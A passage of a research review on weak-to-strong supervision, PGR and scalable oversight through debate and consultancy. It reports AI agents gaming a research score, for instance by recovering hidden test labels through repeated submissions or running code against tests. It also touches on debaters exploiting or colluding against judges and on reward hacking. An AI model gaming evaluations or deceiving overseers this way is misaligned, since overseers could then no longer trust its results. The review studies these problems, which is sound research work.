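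Zeinalpour and Najafi then give the student more random features than the supervisor. Whichever is scarcer, labels or student width, determines how much of the supervisor's error the student filters out. When labels are scarcer, the student gains only if their number stays within a limited range. When width is scarcer, the student must exceed a minimum width to gain, and more labels help. This explains why the student in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, which can't represent all the supervisor's features, isn't harmed by weak labels, however many it sees.

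Zeinalpour and Najafi see the same pattern in a large study of language-model distillation by Busbridge and colleagues, in which too many teacher-labelled examples drove the gain towards zero even when the student was much more capable. Oh et al. (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, similarly find that, with plenty of data, a nonlinear student gains early in training, when it corrects wrong labels, and that further training can reduce the gain. If an experiment uses the same number of labels for every student size, that number may therefore suit some sizes better than others, which may explain part of the trend in PGR.

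### Shared mistakes in language models

If students inherit the errors they share with their supervisors, similar models should gain less from each other. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their similarity measure is based on how much more often two models agree than independent models of the same accuracy would. On yes-or-no questions, two independent models that are each 90% accurate agree 82% of the time. If two models with that accuracy agree 91% of the time, they are halfway from 82% to 100%, so their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also accounts for the probabilities that the models give to each answer.

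Goel and colleagues paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained each of the 12 pairs on 15 of OpenAI's language tasks with the confidence loss. The more similar the two models were on a task before the weak-to-strong training, the less the student improved over its own starting accuracy (a correlation of −0.85). Much of this correlation reflects differences in accuracy between the two models. With the accuracy gap held constant, the correlation was −0.35, which accounts for about 12% of the remaining variation.

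The PGR also depends heavily on the choice of ceiling. Averaged across all 180 runs, the supervisors scored 79.2%, the weakly trained students 82.5% and the students trained on correct labels 86.3%, which gives a PGR of 0.46. Goel and colleagues propose a higher ceiling of 89.2%, which also counts questions that the supervisor gets right and the usual ceiling model gets wrong. Against this ceiling, the PGR falls to 0.33 and the shortfall grows from 3.8 points to 6.7. Nobody has yet trained a student that reaches the higher ceiling. On questions that only the supervisor got right, the students scored 42.2%, which the paper attributes to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. Some of those answers may be lucky guesses, since the questions have only two options.

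The same paper finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on two broad benchmarks and in the individual subject categories. Question difficulty explained little of the rise, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions.

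If this continues, developers who use one generation of models to supervise the next may recover a smaller fraction. In the formula from *Discrepancies are Virtue*, raising the overlap from 50 to 70 of the supervisor's 100 dimensions lowers PGR from 0.5 to 0.3. But the comparison of 130 models covers only models of similar ability, so it doesn't show how similar a supervisor is to a student far ahead of it. It also doesn't measure how similar models' mistakes are to those of human supervisors. In OpenAI's experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, which is evidence against a falling fraction.

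### Which assumptions fail for language models

The most doubtful assumption is that the student starts from zero, because language models start from pretraining. The limit on random-feature students doesn't apply to a student that starts there. The student instead lies in a ball that runs from its pretrained function to the supervisor's, so if the pretrained function is close to correct, the student can end up close to correct even under a very weak supervisor. This fits GPT-4's high PGR with the confidence loss under even the smallest supervisor, and the failure of students from early pretraining checkpoints. The chess results show that a good starting point isn't enough, since students with much weaker supervisors lost skill they already had.

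The misfit bound has a different limitation. It covers a student that trains only its last layer, but developers usually finetune every layer, and the set of functions the student can reach is then not convex. Moniri and Hassani note that Burns and colleagues got substantially larger gains when they updated the whole model, so the guarantee covers the less successful version of the method. Students can also be less accurate than their supervisors, as several of the Pythia students were on QuaRTz. Those students must have disagreed with their supervisors on some questions, so disagreement alone doesn't ensure a gain in accuracy.

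The assumption that the student can represent the task looks reasonable for language tasks with a nearly perfect ceiling, but doubtful for reward modelling, where no ceiling exceeded about 72%. Either the models can't fully represent people's preferences or the preferences are inconsistent, and in both cases the extra error terms may be larger than the gain.

Real supervisors also combine the two kinds of weakness that the theories treat separately, since a small model finetuned on limited data is both too simple and affected by noise. Researchers could separate the two effects by training supervisors of one size on different numbers of labels, and supervisors of different sizes on the same number. The theory predicts that PGR will stay roughly level in the first experiment and fall in the second. Liu and Alahi's image experiment comes closest to the first, and its PGR fell as the supervisor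 got weaker. But it varied training time rather than the number of labels, so it doesn't settle the question.

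## Does a fraction reached on small models carry over to frontier models?

The little evidence available suggests that a fraction reached on small models does not reliably carry over to frontier models. In April 2026 Anthropic reported a PGR of 0.97 for a pair of small open models. When its researchers tried one of the successful methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. In an August 2026 study, a Claude model closed 65% of a gap in a slightly stronger Claude model, but that figure measures a different gap from PGR.

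### Agents that search for better methods

Wen and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do weak-to-strong research on their own. The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has eight times as many parameters. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers is better. In OpenAI's experiments, plain finetuning recovered only about 10% of the gap on this kind of task.

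Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods: training on all the weak labels, training only on the confident ones, eliciting labels from the strong model without supervision, and training the strong model to write critiques that help the weak one judge. The best result was a PGR of 0.23.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem, each with its own workspace and a different, loosely worded research direction. The agents could train models, share findings and code, and send predictions to a server that returned a PGR. After five days, or a combined 800 hours, the best entry had a PGR of 0.97, which cut the unrecovered share from 77% to 3%. The work cost about $18,000. In another run, agents without assigned directions soon settled on similar ideas and reached almost triple the human result.

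### The best method they describe

Wen and colleagues do not say which method produced the 0.97. The best one they describe in detail scored 0.93, and it relies heavily on what the student already knows:

1. The student reads each pair of answers in both orders. A probe on the student's activations learns to give confident verdicts that stay the same when the order changes. This step needs no labels, but the probe can't tell which of its two verdicts means "the first answer is better". The method picks the reading that agrees with the weak supervisor more often.
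2. Each training example gets a weight. If the probe and the supervisor agree, the weight is the higher of their two confidences. If they disagree, the weight is very small, because one of them must be wrong.
3. The student trains for one pass on the supervisor's labels and sees the highly weighted examples more often.
4. The method makes small random changes to some of the student's parameters and moves them in whichever direction makes its verdicts more confident and more consistent.
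5. Sixteen students with different random seeds go through these steps, and the method averages their predictions after dropping the most extreme ones.

The score in step 4 multiplies consistency by confidence. Suppose the student gives an answer a 90% chance of being better when it comes first, and an 80% chance when it comes second. The two estimates differ by 10 percentage points, so consistency is 0.9. The first estimate, 90%, is 80% of the way from 50% to 100%, so confidence is 0.8 and the score is 0.72. A student that gave the same answer 55% both times would score only 0.1.

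This score does not depend on whether the verdict is right. The method works if the student's confident and consistent verdicts are mostly correct, which is close to the salience explanation that Burns and colleagues proposed. A student that represents the task poorly could become more confident without becoming more accurate.

### New tasks for the same models

Wen and colleagues next tested two of the agents' methods on tasks not used in the search, judging whether solutions to mathematics problems and computer programs are correct. They retuned the settings but did not change the methods' design. According to Anthropic, the agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about double the human-tuned result for coding. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on coding. It relied on the student's predictions before any training,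 which were much less accurate for code than for mathematics.

Changing only the task halved the best method's PGR. Some drop was to be expected, because 0.97 was the highest of many scores, and a method that ranks first partly by luck usually does worse on new data. The agents could submit predictions without limit, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge in effect turned the test set into a validation set, data for choosing between methods.

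### Entries that gamed the score

Some agents raised their PGR without improving the student. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the supervisor and had the student choose that answer. On the coding task, agents ran the programs against tests and read the results. They also worked out which programs came from the same language model and which of those models made fewer mistakes.

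Agents also recovered hidden test labels by changing their prediction on one test question at a time and checking whether PGR went up. If it did, the new answer was correct. They did this for the five questions they were least sure about. Wen and colleagues found that a cap on submissions stopped such tricks only when it was very strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, but none of the researchers had predicted the tricks. Testing on harder or different questions, the usual check for shortcuts, did not always expose them, because some of the patterns in the mathematics and coding data also held for those questions. The researchers therefore ran the main search on chat answers, which were harder to game.

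On tasks without an answer key, such tricks would be harder to catch. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation pushes an agent's mistakes towards those that human reviewers are least likely to notice. PGR needs correct labels, so it can't reveal these mistakes on the tasks where supervisors are furthest behind.

### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

The researchers ran the production trial on Anthropic's own training infrastructure, using a dataset of preferences between helpful chat answers. Anthropic's announcement calls the method they tried the agents' most effective one, but according to the technical account it scored 0.78 on the small models, which was good but not the best.

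The method tries to correct the weak labels before the student trains on them. It has the untrained strong model choose between the two answers, using several prompts and both orders, and records how strongly the model favors each answer. It then estimates how often the supervisor is wrong on each kind of example and combines that estimate with the strong model's preference to get a probability for the correct label. The student trains on these probabilities, and two further rounds update them using the student's own predictions.

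Suppose the strong model gives answer A an 80% chance of being better, while the supervisor prefers B and is right on 70% of such examples. Bayes' rule gives A a probability of

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63$$

so the corrected label is A. If the strong model has no preference, the same calculation gives A only 0.3, and the corrected label simply repeats the supervisor's B.

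Something like the second case seems to have happened with Sonnet 4. Its leanings on the production data were too weak to correct many labels, and the best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out what the model knew, since they had it answer only A or B without reasoning first. Anthropic likewise points to the simple scoring and notes that the trial covered only one idea.

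This failure resembles the one on coding, where a method also depended on the student's untrained predictions. The agents' methods exploit particular features of the models and data they were developed on, and Wen and colleagues conclude that a method transfers only if the new setting has those features.

### Claude Sonnet 5 and an early Opus 4.8

In the August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) instead had the agents reduce specific kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception or giving in to a user's mistaken belief. In the main experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods for open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of what Anthropic calls the safety gap, depending on the failure.

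A further experiment reversed the roles, with the weaker model trying to improve the stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some initial training on alignment-relevant data but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could only create training data, not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 datasets, and the best one, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72% on the same scale.

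The measure comes from Petri, an audit tool in which one model stages conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour and another judges the result. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's web version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gives the scale as 1 to 10, where 1 is safest. For each kind of failure, the floor is the model's score before the new training, and the ceiling is a perfect score of 1. In a similar experiment on the open model GLM-4-32B, for example, the rating for sexual content fell from 5.86 to 3.25. That is 2.61 of a possible 4.86 points, so the training closed 54% of the gap.

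Chen and colleagues combine ten such fractions into an overall score by multiplying the geometric mean of those that improved by the share of the ten that improved. A score of 65% can therefore mean that all ten failures improved by about 65%, or that eight improved by about 81% and two did not improve.

### Why 65% is not a PGR of 0.65

This fraction has the same form as PGR, but its reference points are different.

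| | PGR in the April study | Safety gap closed in the August study |
|---|---|---|
| A score of 0 means | The student is as accurate as its weak supervisor | The model behaves as it did before the new training |
| A score of 1 means | The student matches the same model trained on correct labels | The model gets a perfect audit score |
| The weaker model's job | It labels the training data | It designs the training data |

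Sonnet 5's behaviour isn't part of the calculation, so the 65% doesn't show whether Opus 4.8 ended up better or worse aligned than Sonnet 5. The ceiling here is a perfect audit score, and nobody knows whether any useful model can reach it, whereas some copy of the student has reached the ceiling in PGR. If the released Opus 4.8 were the ceiling instead, the result would be about 0.90 (65 divided by 72), assuming that both versions improved on all ten failures.

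Sonnet 5 also had help that a weak supervisor doesn't get, because the audit scored each dataset it tried, much as an answer key would. The result therefore depends on how well the audit finds bad behaviour as well as on Sonnet 5's ability. The 65% is probably somewhat too high, because it is the best of more than 50 attempts on that audit.

The two models were nearly equal in general capability. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the Opus 4.8 checkpoint scores 158. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that is about seven weeks of progress. The experiment shows that a slightly weaker model can do useful alignment work on a stronger one, but it provides little evidence about larger capability gaps.

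The study's other results don't establish a trend with size either. The agents' methods still worked when Chen and colleagues used them to train models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, but a method that still works may close a smaller fraction of the gap. By EleutherAI's rule of thumb, 4.7 times the parameters means about 22 times the compute, or 1.3 orders of magnitude.

In two week-long runs with the same kind of audit, the best accepted scores were 22% for GLM-4-32B and 39% for Qwen2.5-72B. Even with the 65% for Opus 4.8, these scores don't establish that the fraction rises with model size. Chen and colleagues warn against comparing the two open models, which come from different families and started from different baselines, and the Opus checkpoint differs from both in its earlier training. The scores also depend on what the researchers reject. One version of GLM-4-32B reached 48%, but they rejected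 it because it refused too many harmless requests.

High scores did not always carry over to other tests, even for a single model. When agents optimised against one benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model processes), their best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but −12% and 2% on two related ones. Chen and colleagues therefore had the agents optimise against three to five benchmarks at once in the main experiments.

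The agents' cheating was less of a problem than in April. A monitoring model flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly for rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score, and none of the flagged attempts became a reported result. A larger uncertainty for frontier models is whether the improvements survive the extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks that such models usually go through, which Chen and colleagues did not test.

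### Two reasons for optimism in small experiments

Burns and colleagues use the term *imitation saliency* for the first of the two differences, described earlier, that could make their laboratory scores too optimistic. Future models may copy human mistakes more easily than the students copied a smaller model's mistakes.

If larger models become better at predicting people, copying could increase with size under human supervision even though it decreased under model supervision. More copying could lower PGR, as in the earlier example of a supervisor that is 70% accurate, where PGR was 73% when the student copied 40% of the supervisor's mistakes and 28% when it copied 70%.

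The test that puts the supervisor's verdict in the prompt shows what happens when copying takes no effort, but not how easily a future model would copy people. Burns and colleagues suggest a more direct check by having children of about eight or nine supervise the strongest models.

The second difference is *pretraining leakage*, meaning that the pretraining text contains human-level examples of the test tasks. For instance, Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that questions like those in SciQ appeared in some form in GPT-4's pretraining data. If abilities are harder to draw out when the pretraining text has no such examples, PGR could stay high while models approach human level and fall once they pass it.

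The students in the image experiment learned without category labels, which avoids this problem, and they still recovered about half of the gap. Weak supervision can therefore draw out an ability that the student never saw demonstrated. But the experiment didn't include a matching student that had seen labelled images, so it can't show how much leakage raises PGR on the language tasks.

Neither Anthropic study tests these differences directly. The supervisor in the April study was again a small model, so its mistakes were not human ones. Wen and colleagues made sure that the student couldn't solve their datasets just by remembering its pretraining data. This removes the most obvious form of leakage, but the student had still read plenty of human reasoning about similar problems. The August study had no weak labels to imitate. Goel and colleagues found that models make more similar mistakes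 as they become more capable, which is relevant to imitation, but they compared models with each other, not with people.

### What one null result can show

The Sonnet 4 trial shows that a method with a high PGR on small models can fail to help on a production model, at least without further adaptation. This is a reason to distrust any forecast that assumes a PGR of 0.97, or even 0.78, will carry over to a frontier model.

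This comparison can't show that performance gap recovered (PGR) falls with model size, because the dataset, the training setup and the way of questioning the model also changed. The coding results show that changing the task alone can halve a method's PGR or make the method harmful. Two model sizes would also be too few to distinguish a steady decline from a sudden drop or a single bad run.

A gain that is statistically indistinguishable from zero may still be useful. Wen and colleagues do not report the supervisor's score or the ceiling for this trial, so the 0.5-point gain cannot be converted to PGR. Suppose the uncertainty was one point either way (an invented figure), which would put the true effect between −0.5 and 1.5 points. If the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling was 5 points, the method would have added between −0.1 and 0.3 to PGR, clearly less than the 0.55 by which it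 beat the human-tuned methods on the small models. If the gap was 1.5 points, the method could have added anything from −0.33 to 1.0, and we could learn almost nothing from the trial about whether the method carried over.

To detect a trend, a trial would have to keep the supervisor, task and training method fixed, use at least three student sizes, and report the floor and ceiling for each. Researchers would also have to retune the method's settings at every size, since otherwise a drop in the fraction might only mean that the old settings no longer suit the model.

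Even then, the results would describe one method. Wen and colleagues found that ideas involving reinforcement learning or examples in the prompt mostly failed on their small models, and they expect some might work on more capable ones. A search on small models would discard those ideas before anyone tried them on a large one. Researchers would have to run the search on frontier models to find out how much of the gap the best method can close there, and each experiment would take far more compute than the agents' runs, which lasted under two hours.

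## Does assisted oversight keep pace as the overseer falls behind?

Assisted oversight keeps pace in some settings and falls behind in others. Judges usually do better when they hear a debate than when they listen to one model, and they sometimes improve as the debaters get stronger. But the weakest judges gain little or nothing from debate, and results with newer models are mixed. Experiments that rate overseers and overseen systems separately suggest that the outcome depends heavily on the task.

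### Turning a judge's accuracy into a fraction

In a typical debate experiment, two copies of the strong model write their arguments at the same time in each round, after reading the earlier rounds. The judge then decides from the whole transcript.

In consultancy, the judge can question a single model, called the consultant, before deciding. Researchers usually run each question twice, once with the consultant defending the right answer and once with it defending the wrong one, so a judge who believed every consultant would score 50%. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that ordinary use of AI has the same structure, since a person often has to decide whether to accept one model's answer.

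The table gives the results of the reading experiment by Khan and colleagues, and adds the accuracy of people who questioned a consultant. The floor is again the unaided judge.

| Judges | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate | Ceiling | Fraction, consultancy | Fraction, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 75.6% | 92.5% | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| People, ceiling from an earlier study | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% | 0.62 | 0.97 |
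| People, perfect ceiling | 60% | 78% | 88% | 100% | 0.45 | 0.70 |

An appendix to the paper reports the same fraction, called PGR after Burns and colleagues, for a larger set of 400 questions. Debate recovered about 60% of the gap. In the same appendix, stronger judges did better when given the story and after a debate, but consultancy helped them little more than it helped weaker judges. PGR for consultancy therefore fell as judges improved, and debate's lead over the other methods grew.

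### More persuasive debaters

Khan and colleagues also tested what happens when the strong side becomes more persuasive. They had models write several arguments and kept the one that another model found most persuasive, or revised an argument after a model criticised it. This gave them 20 debaters of varying skill, which they rated in a tournament with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. When copies of the same debater argued against each other, the judge was more accurate if the debaters had higher ratings.

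More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. If a consultant convinces the judge with probability $w_c$ when it defends the correct answer and $w_i$ when it defends the incorrect one, then

$$\text{judge accuracy} = \frac{w_c + (1 - w_i)}{2}$$

If a consultant argues for the correct answer half the time, and convinces the judge 80% of the time when it is right and 60% when it is wrong, the judge's accuracy is 60%. If the consultant becomes more persuasive and these rates rise to 90% and 80%, accuracy drops to 55%. A consultant that always won would leave it at 50%. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained with human feedback already argue well for correct answers, so optimisation has more room to improve their arguments for wrong ones. In a debate the opponent also becomes more persuasive, and in these experiments the debater with the correct answer gained more.

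The floor and ceiling both measure the judge without debaters, so making the debaters stronger changes neither. The fraction then rises or falls with the judge's accuracy when the debaters help. In weak-to-strong training, by contrast, a larger student usually raises the ceiling.

The reading task favoured debate by letting debaters quote the story, with a tool that marked each quote as genuine or not. Judges did worse when the debaters could only argue, because a debater defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. Khan and colleagues expect that debate will be useful only if it includes evidence the judge can verify.

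### Judges of different strength

Kenton and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine tasks with four judges: Gemma 7B (the weakest), GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5. The debaters and consultants were always Gemini Pro 1.5. Debate beat consultancy on all the tasks, but it compared less favourably with an unaided judge.

On the reading tasks, every judge except Gemma 7B was more accurate with debate than without help. All the judges were most accurate when they could read the article themselves, so the gap-closed fraction was about 0 for Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, and between 0 and 1 for the others.

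On questions with no text to withhold from the judge, such as mathematics and logic, Gemma 7B did worse after a debate than on its own, so its gap-closed fraction was negative. GPT-3.5 gained from debate (p = 0.037), and the result for Gemini Pro 1.0 was not statistically significant. Gemini Pro 1.5, which was as strong as the debaters, also did worse with debate.

A judge needs enough ability to follow the arguments, but one as capable as the debaters may have little to learn from them, so the recovered fraction doesn't simply fall as the judge gets weaker. Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from the exchange. They also suspect that ordinary training prepares models better for answering questions than for judging debates, which finetuning might correct.

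*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* offers a similar explanation for why cooperation between advisers helped its weakest judge more than debate did. A weak judge may find it easier to check an agreement reached step by step than to choose between sophisticated opposing arguments.

Stronger debaters had a smaller effect than in the earlier study. On the reading tasks, judge accuracy rose with the debaters' ratings, but on the other questions it differed little between debaters. The judge already had all the relevant information on those questions, so it depended less on what the debaters revealed.

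Kenton and colleagues also let the strong model choose its own answer, as a model would in practice. It chose correctly on 88% of the reading questions, 84% of the questions without a text and 71% of those with images. With a single consultant, the judge was about as likely to be convinced when the consultant was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued against the model's choice, the judge caught wrong choices much more often but also rejected more correct ones. Training on the judge's verdicts from consultancy would therefore risk reinforcing the strong model's mistakes.

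### Debate with newer models

The 2024 results are dated, since GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini Pro 1.5 were among the strongest models then and several generations have since overtaken them. More recent studies use stronger debaters and harder questions, and still find that debate helps some judges and not others.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested five pairs of models on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. The stronger model proposed a solution, and a second copy of that model could agree or disagree with it. The weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, one model defended its own solution without a critic.

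The table gives the share of problems that each model solved alone. The last column shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by always approving.

| Task | Stronger model and judge | Solved alone | Difference | Gain in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | 8.5 points | +14.0 points |
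| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | 13.2 points | −0.2 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7%, 59.0% | 8.7 points | +1.4 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | 50.0 points | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | 31.7 points | +15.7 points |

The size of the ability gap does not predict the gain from debate. Among the programming pairs, the one with the widest gap gained nothing, while a pair with a narrower gap gained 14 points. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the two pairs that didn't benefit, where the judge checked the solution far less often once a critic had spoken.

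The improvement came mainly from rejecting wrong solutions that the judge would otherwise have approved. One independent criticism gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, according to the study. Its baseline is also stronger than an unaided judge, so the gains can't be converted into the fractions given above.

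*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which debate helped people more consistently than it helped models. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life. The researchers chose participants so that about half started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Each participant picked an answer, read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and picked again.

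Debate raised participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, closing 0.28 of the gap to a perfect score. Consultancy took other participants from 51.3% to 48.8%, a fraction of about −0.05, indistinguishable from no effect. In the 2024 reading experiment, debate closed 0.70 of the gap, but the two debate figures don't show a decline over time because the setups differed. In 2024, debaters could quote from a hidden text, and the judges had been through a training and selection phase. In the newer experiment, debaters had to change people's minds about general facts.

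The language-model judges were less consistent. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, a fraction of 0.37, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a fraction of −0.43 (p = 0.068, so the drop may be due to chance). Both already answered most questions correctly, so the gap was only about 15 points and small changes in accuracy shift the fraction a lot. Debate brought no comparable gain in most of the other settings, including with weaker open models.

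Carro and colleagues also tested panels of judges. With weighted voting, human accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, but panels of language models did not improve significantly, even with more members. In panels of similar models, a minority with the right answer gave in to the majority more often than a minority with the wrong one. The opposite happened in diverse panels, which fits the earlier finding that similar models share mistakes.

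These studies all measure how debate affects a judge's decision, but training models on those decisions could change the debaters. Carro and colleagues review two training experiments from 2026. Wells and colleagues used a weaker language model as the judge and improved accuracy on mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. A newer study led by Kenton found that debate training reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback, meaning that models less often raised their scores without doing the task properly. Since debaters can learn to exploit a judge, one that keeps up with today's debaters may do worse against debaters trained on its decisions.

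### Separate ratings for the overseer and the overseen system

Studies that test only a few judges can't easily show how oversight changes with ability. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* studies this more systematically by treating oversight as a game between an overseer and the system it oversees. Fourteen language models played both roles in four games, with a few exceptions. In each game, every model received separate Elo ratings for the two roles, since a model may be good at detecting deception but bad at deceiving, or the reverse.

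If the overseer has rating $E_G$ and the overseen system $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give 50%, and an overseer that is 200 points behind wins about 24% of the time.

The researchers then relate each game rating to the model's general ability, $g$. They assume that the rating is flat at first, then rises in a straight line and then becomes flat again:

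$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & \text{if } g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + m\,(g - g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & \text{if } g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

Below $g_1$, a model is not capable enough to play the game, so small differences in ability don't matter. Above $g_2$, it plays as well as the game allows, like a perfect player of noughts and crosses. In between, the game rating rises with general ability at slope $m$. With a slope of 0.5, 100 extra points of general ability add 50 points to the game rating. The overseer and the overseen system each have a separate curve.

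The researchers checked this pattern on a simple game in which players take turns adding one to four to a running count, and whoever says 21 wins. Weak models all played about equally badly. Above that level, play improved steadily with model strength until the best models played perfectly and could improve no further. For the oversight games, the researchers used a statistical test to decide whether the data justified fitting a curve with flat parts or only a straight line.

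| Game | Overseer's rating as general ability rises | Overseen system's rating as general ability rises |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Stays flat |
| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises more slowly |
| Wargames | Rises | Stays roughly flat |
| Backdoor Code | Rises slowly, almost flat | Rises steeply |

In debate, the judge is the overseer. The debaters' rating stays flat because both sides get stronger together, so neither gains an advantage over the judge. The result held on three of the four datasets, while on the fourth, BoolQ, the judge's rating hardly rose either. By the same measure, the debaters' rating would fall in Khan and colleagues' reading task, because stronger debaters made the judge more accurate.

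In the party game Mafia, five villagers talk and then vote to find the one player who is secretly working against them. The villagers are the overseers. General ability helps both roles, but it helps more with finding the hidden player than with hiding.

### Why the general gap alone doesn't determine success

The overseer's chance of winning depends on the difference between the two game ratings. If both models are on the straight part of their curves, each rating is a starting value $b$ plus the slope times general ability. With subscripts $G$ for the overseer and $H$ for the overseen system, and $\Delta = g_H - g_G$ for the gap in general ability, the difference is

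$$E_G - E_H = (b_G - b_H) + (m_G - m_H)\,g_G - m_H\,\Delta$$

The effect of the gap on success depends on the overseen system's slope, $m_H$. If that slope is zero, as it roughly is in debate, widening the gap has no effect. If the overseer's slope equals the system's, success depends only on the gap and the starting values, not on the overseer's own level. If the slopes differ, two overseer-system pairs with the same gap can have different results.

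The table shows invented slopes with equal starting values. The overseer begins at a general rating of 0 and the overseen system at 400. Then either both gain 200 points, keeping the gap at 400, or only the overseen system improves, widening the gap to 800.

| Overseer's slope | Overseen system's slope | Overseer wins at the start | Both gain 200 | Overseen system gains 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
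| 1 | 0 | 50% | 76% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 24% | 36% | 9% |
| 1 | 1 | 9% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 9% | 4% | 1% |

In the second row, the overseer has the steeper slope, as in Mafia. It wins more often when both sides improve, but much less often when only the overseen system improves. A steep slope helps the overseer only if the overseer becomes more capable. The last column is the relevant one for a human overseer, and the result there depends on how much general ability helps the overseen system.

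The researchers also use the fitted lines to plan chains of overseers, each supervising a slightly stronger one.

### Limits of the ratings

The measure of general ability is a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes partly reflect style and other preferences, and the researchers call the ratings an imperfect proxy. The 14 models' ratings span 274 points, from 1103 to 1377, so any claim about a 400-point gap extends the lines beyond the data. Under the researchers' model, the lines should also flatten at some point.

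The researchers prompted the overseen models to act as adversaries. Training them to do so would have been more realistic, but many were proprietary models that outsiders couldn't finetune. A trained adversary might use its general ability better, which would give it a steeper slope. The debate setup also assumes that the debaters oppose each other faithfully, although advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

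The study ran from February to April 2025, and its strongest model was a version of GPT-4o. Newer models have since overtaken all the models in the study. The method could be repeated with current models, but the slopes might be different.

Winning a game also differs from recovering a fraction of a gap. A judge who guesses wins half of the debates, while an overseer who guesses almost never wins the other games. Debate ratings may also rise because more capable judges already know more of the answers, since TruthfulQA, the main dataset for the debate game, withholds no text. Researchers would have to test the same judge without a debate to separate its knowledge from the debate's effect.

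### Measuring the incentive to tell the truth

Judge accuracy can be misleading as well. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a method in which the strong model chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. This method would score well because current models are mostly truthful. If an unaided judge is 60% accurate and the strong model is 90% accurate, blind trust closes 0.75 of the gap between the unaided judge and a perfect score, even though the judge provides no oversight. The fraction would collapse if the model began to lie.

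They propose measuring how much better a model does by defending the truth. Let $p_T$ be the probability that the judge gives to the model's answer when the model defends the true one, and $p_F$ the probability when it defends the false one. The *agent score difference* is

$$\text{ASD} = \log p_T - \log p_F$$

If a judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of these probabilities is about 0.29. If the judge trusts both models blindly, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is 0, so the method gets no credit.

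Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested the measure on 100 grade-school math problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Some of the stronger models could use a calculator, but the judge could not. They reported the results using a related score, with a maximum of 2, instead of the logarithm.

| Method | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Judge alone, rewarding agreement with its own view | 1.235 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.229 |
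| Consultancy, four versions | 0.283 to 0.367 |
| Debate, four versions | 1.366 to 1.423 |

Debate closed between 0.17 and 0.25 of the gap between the floor, which is the judge alone, and the ceiling of 2. Consultancy did far worse than the judge alone. The judge did about as well reading one argument without asking questions as it did with no help, so talking to the consultant seems to have made this judge easier to mislead.

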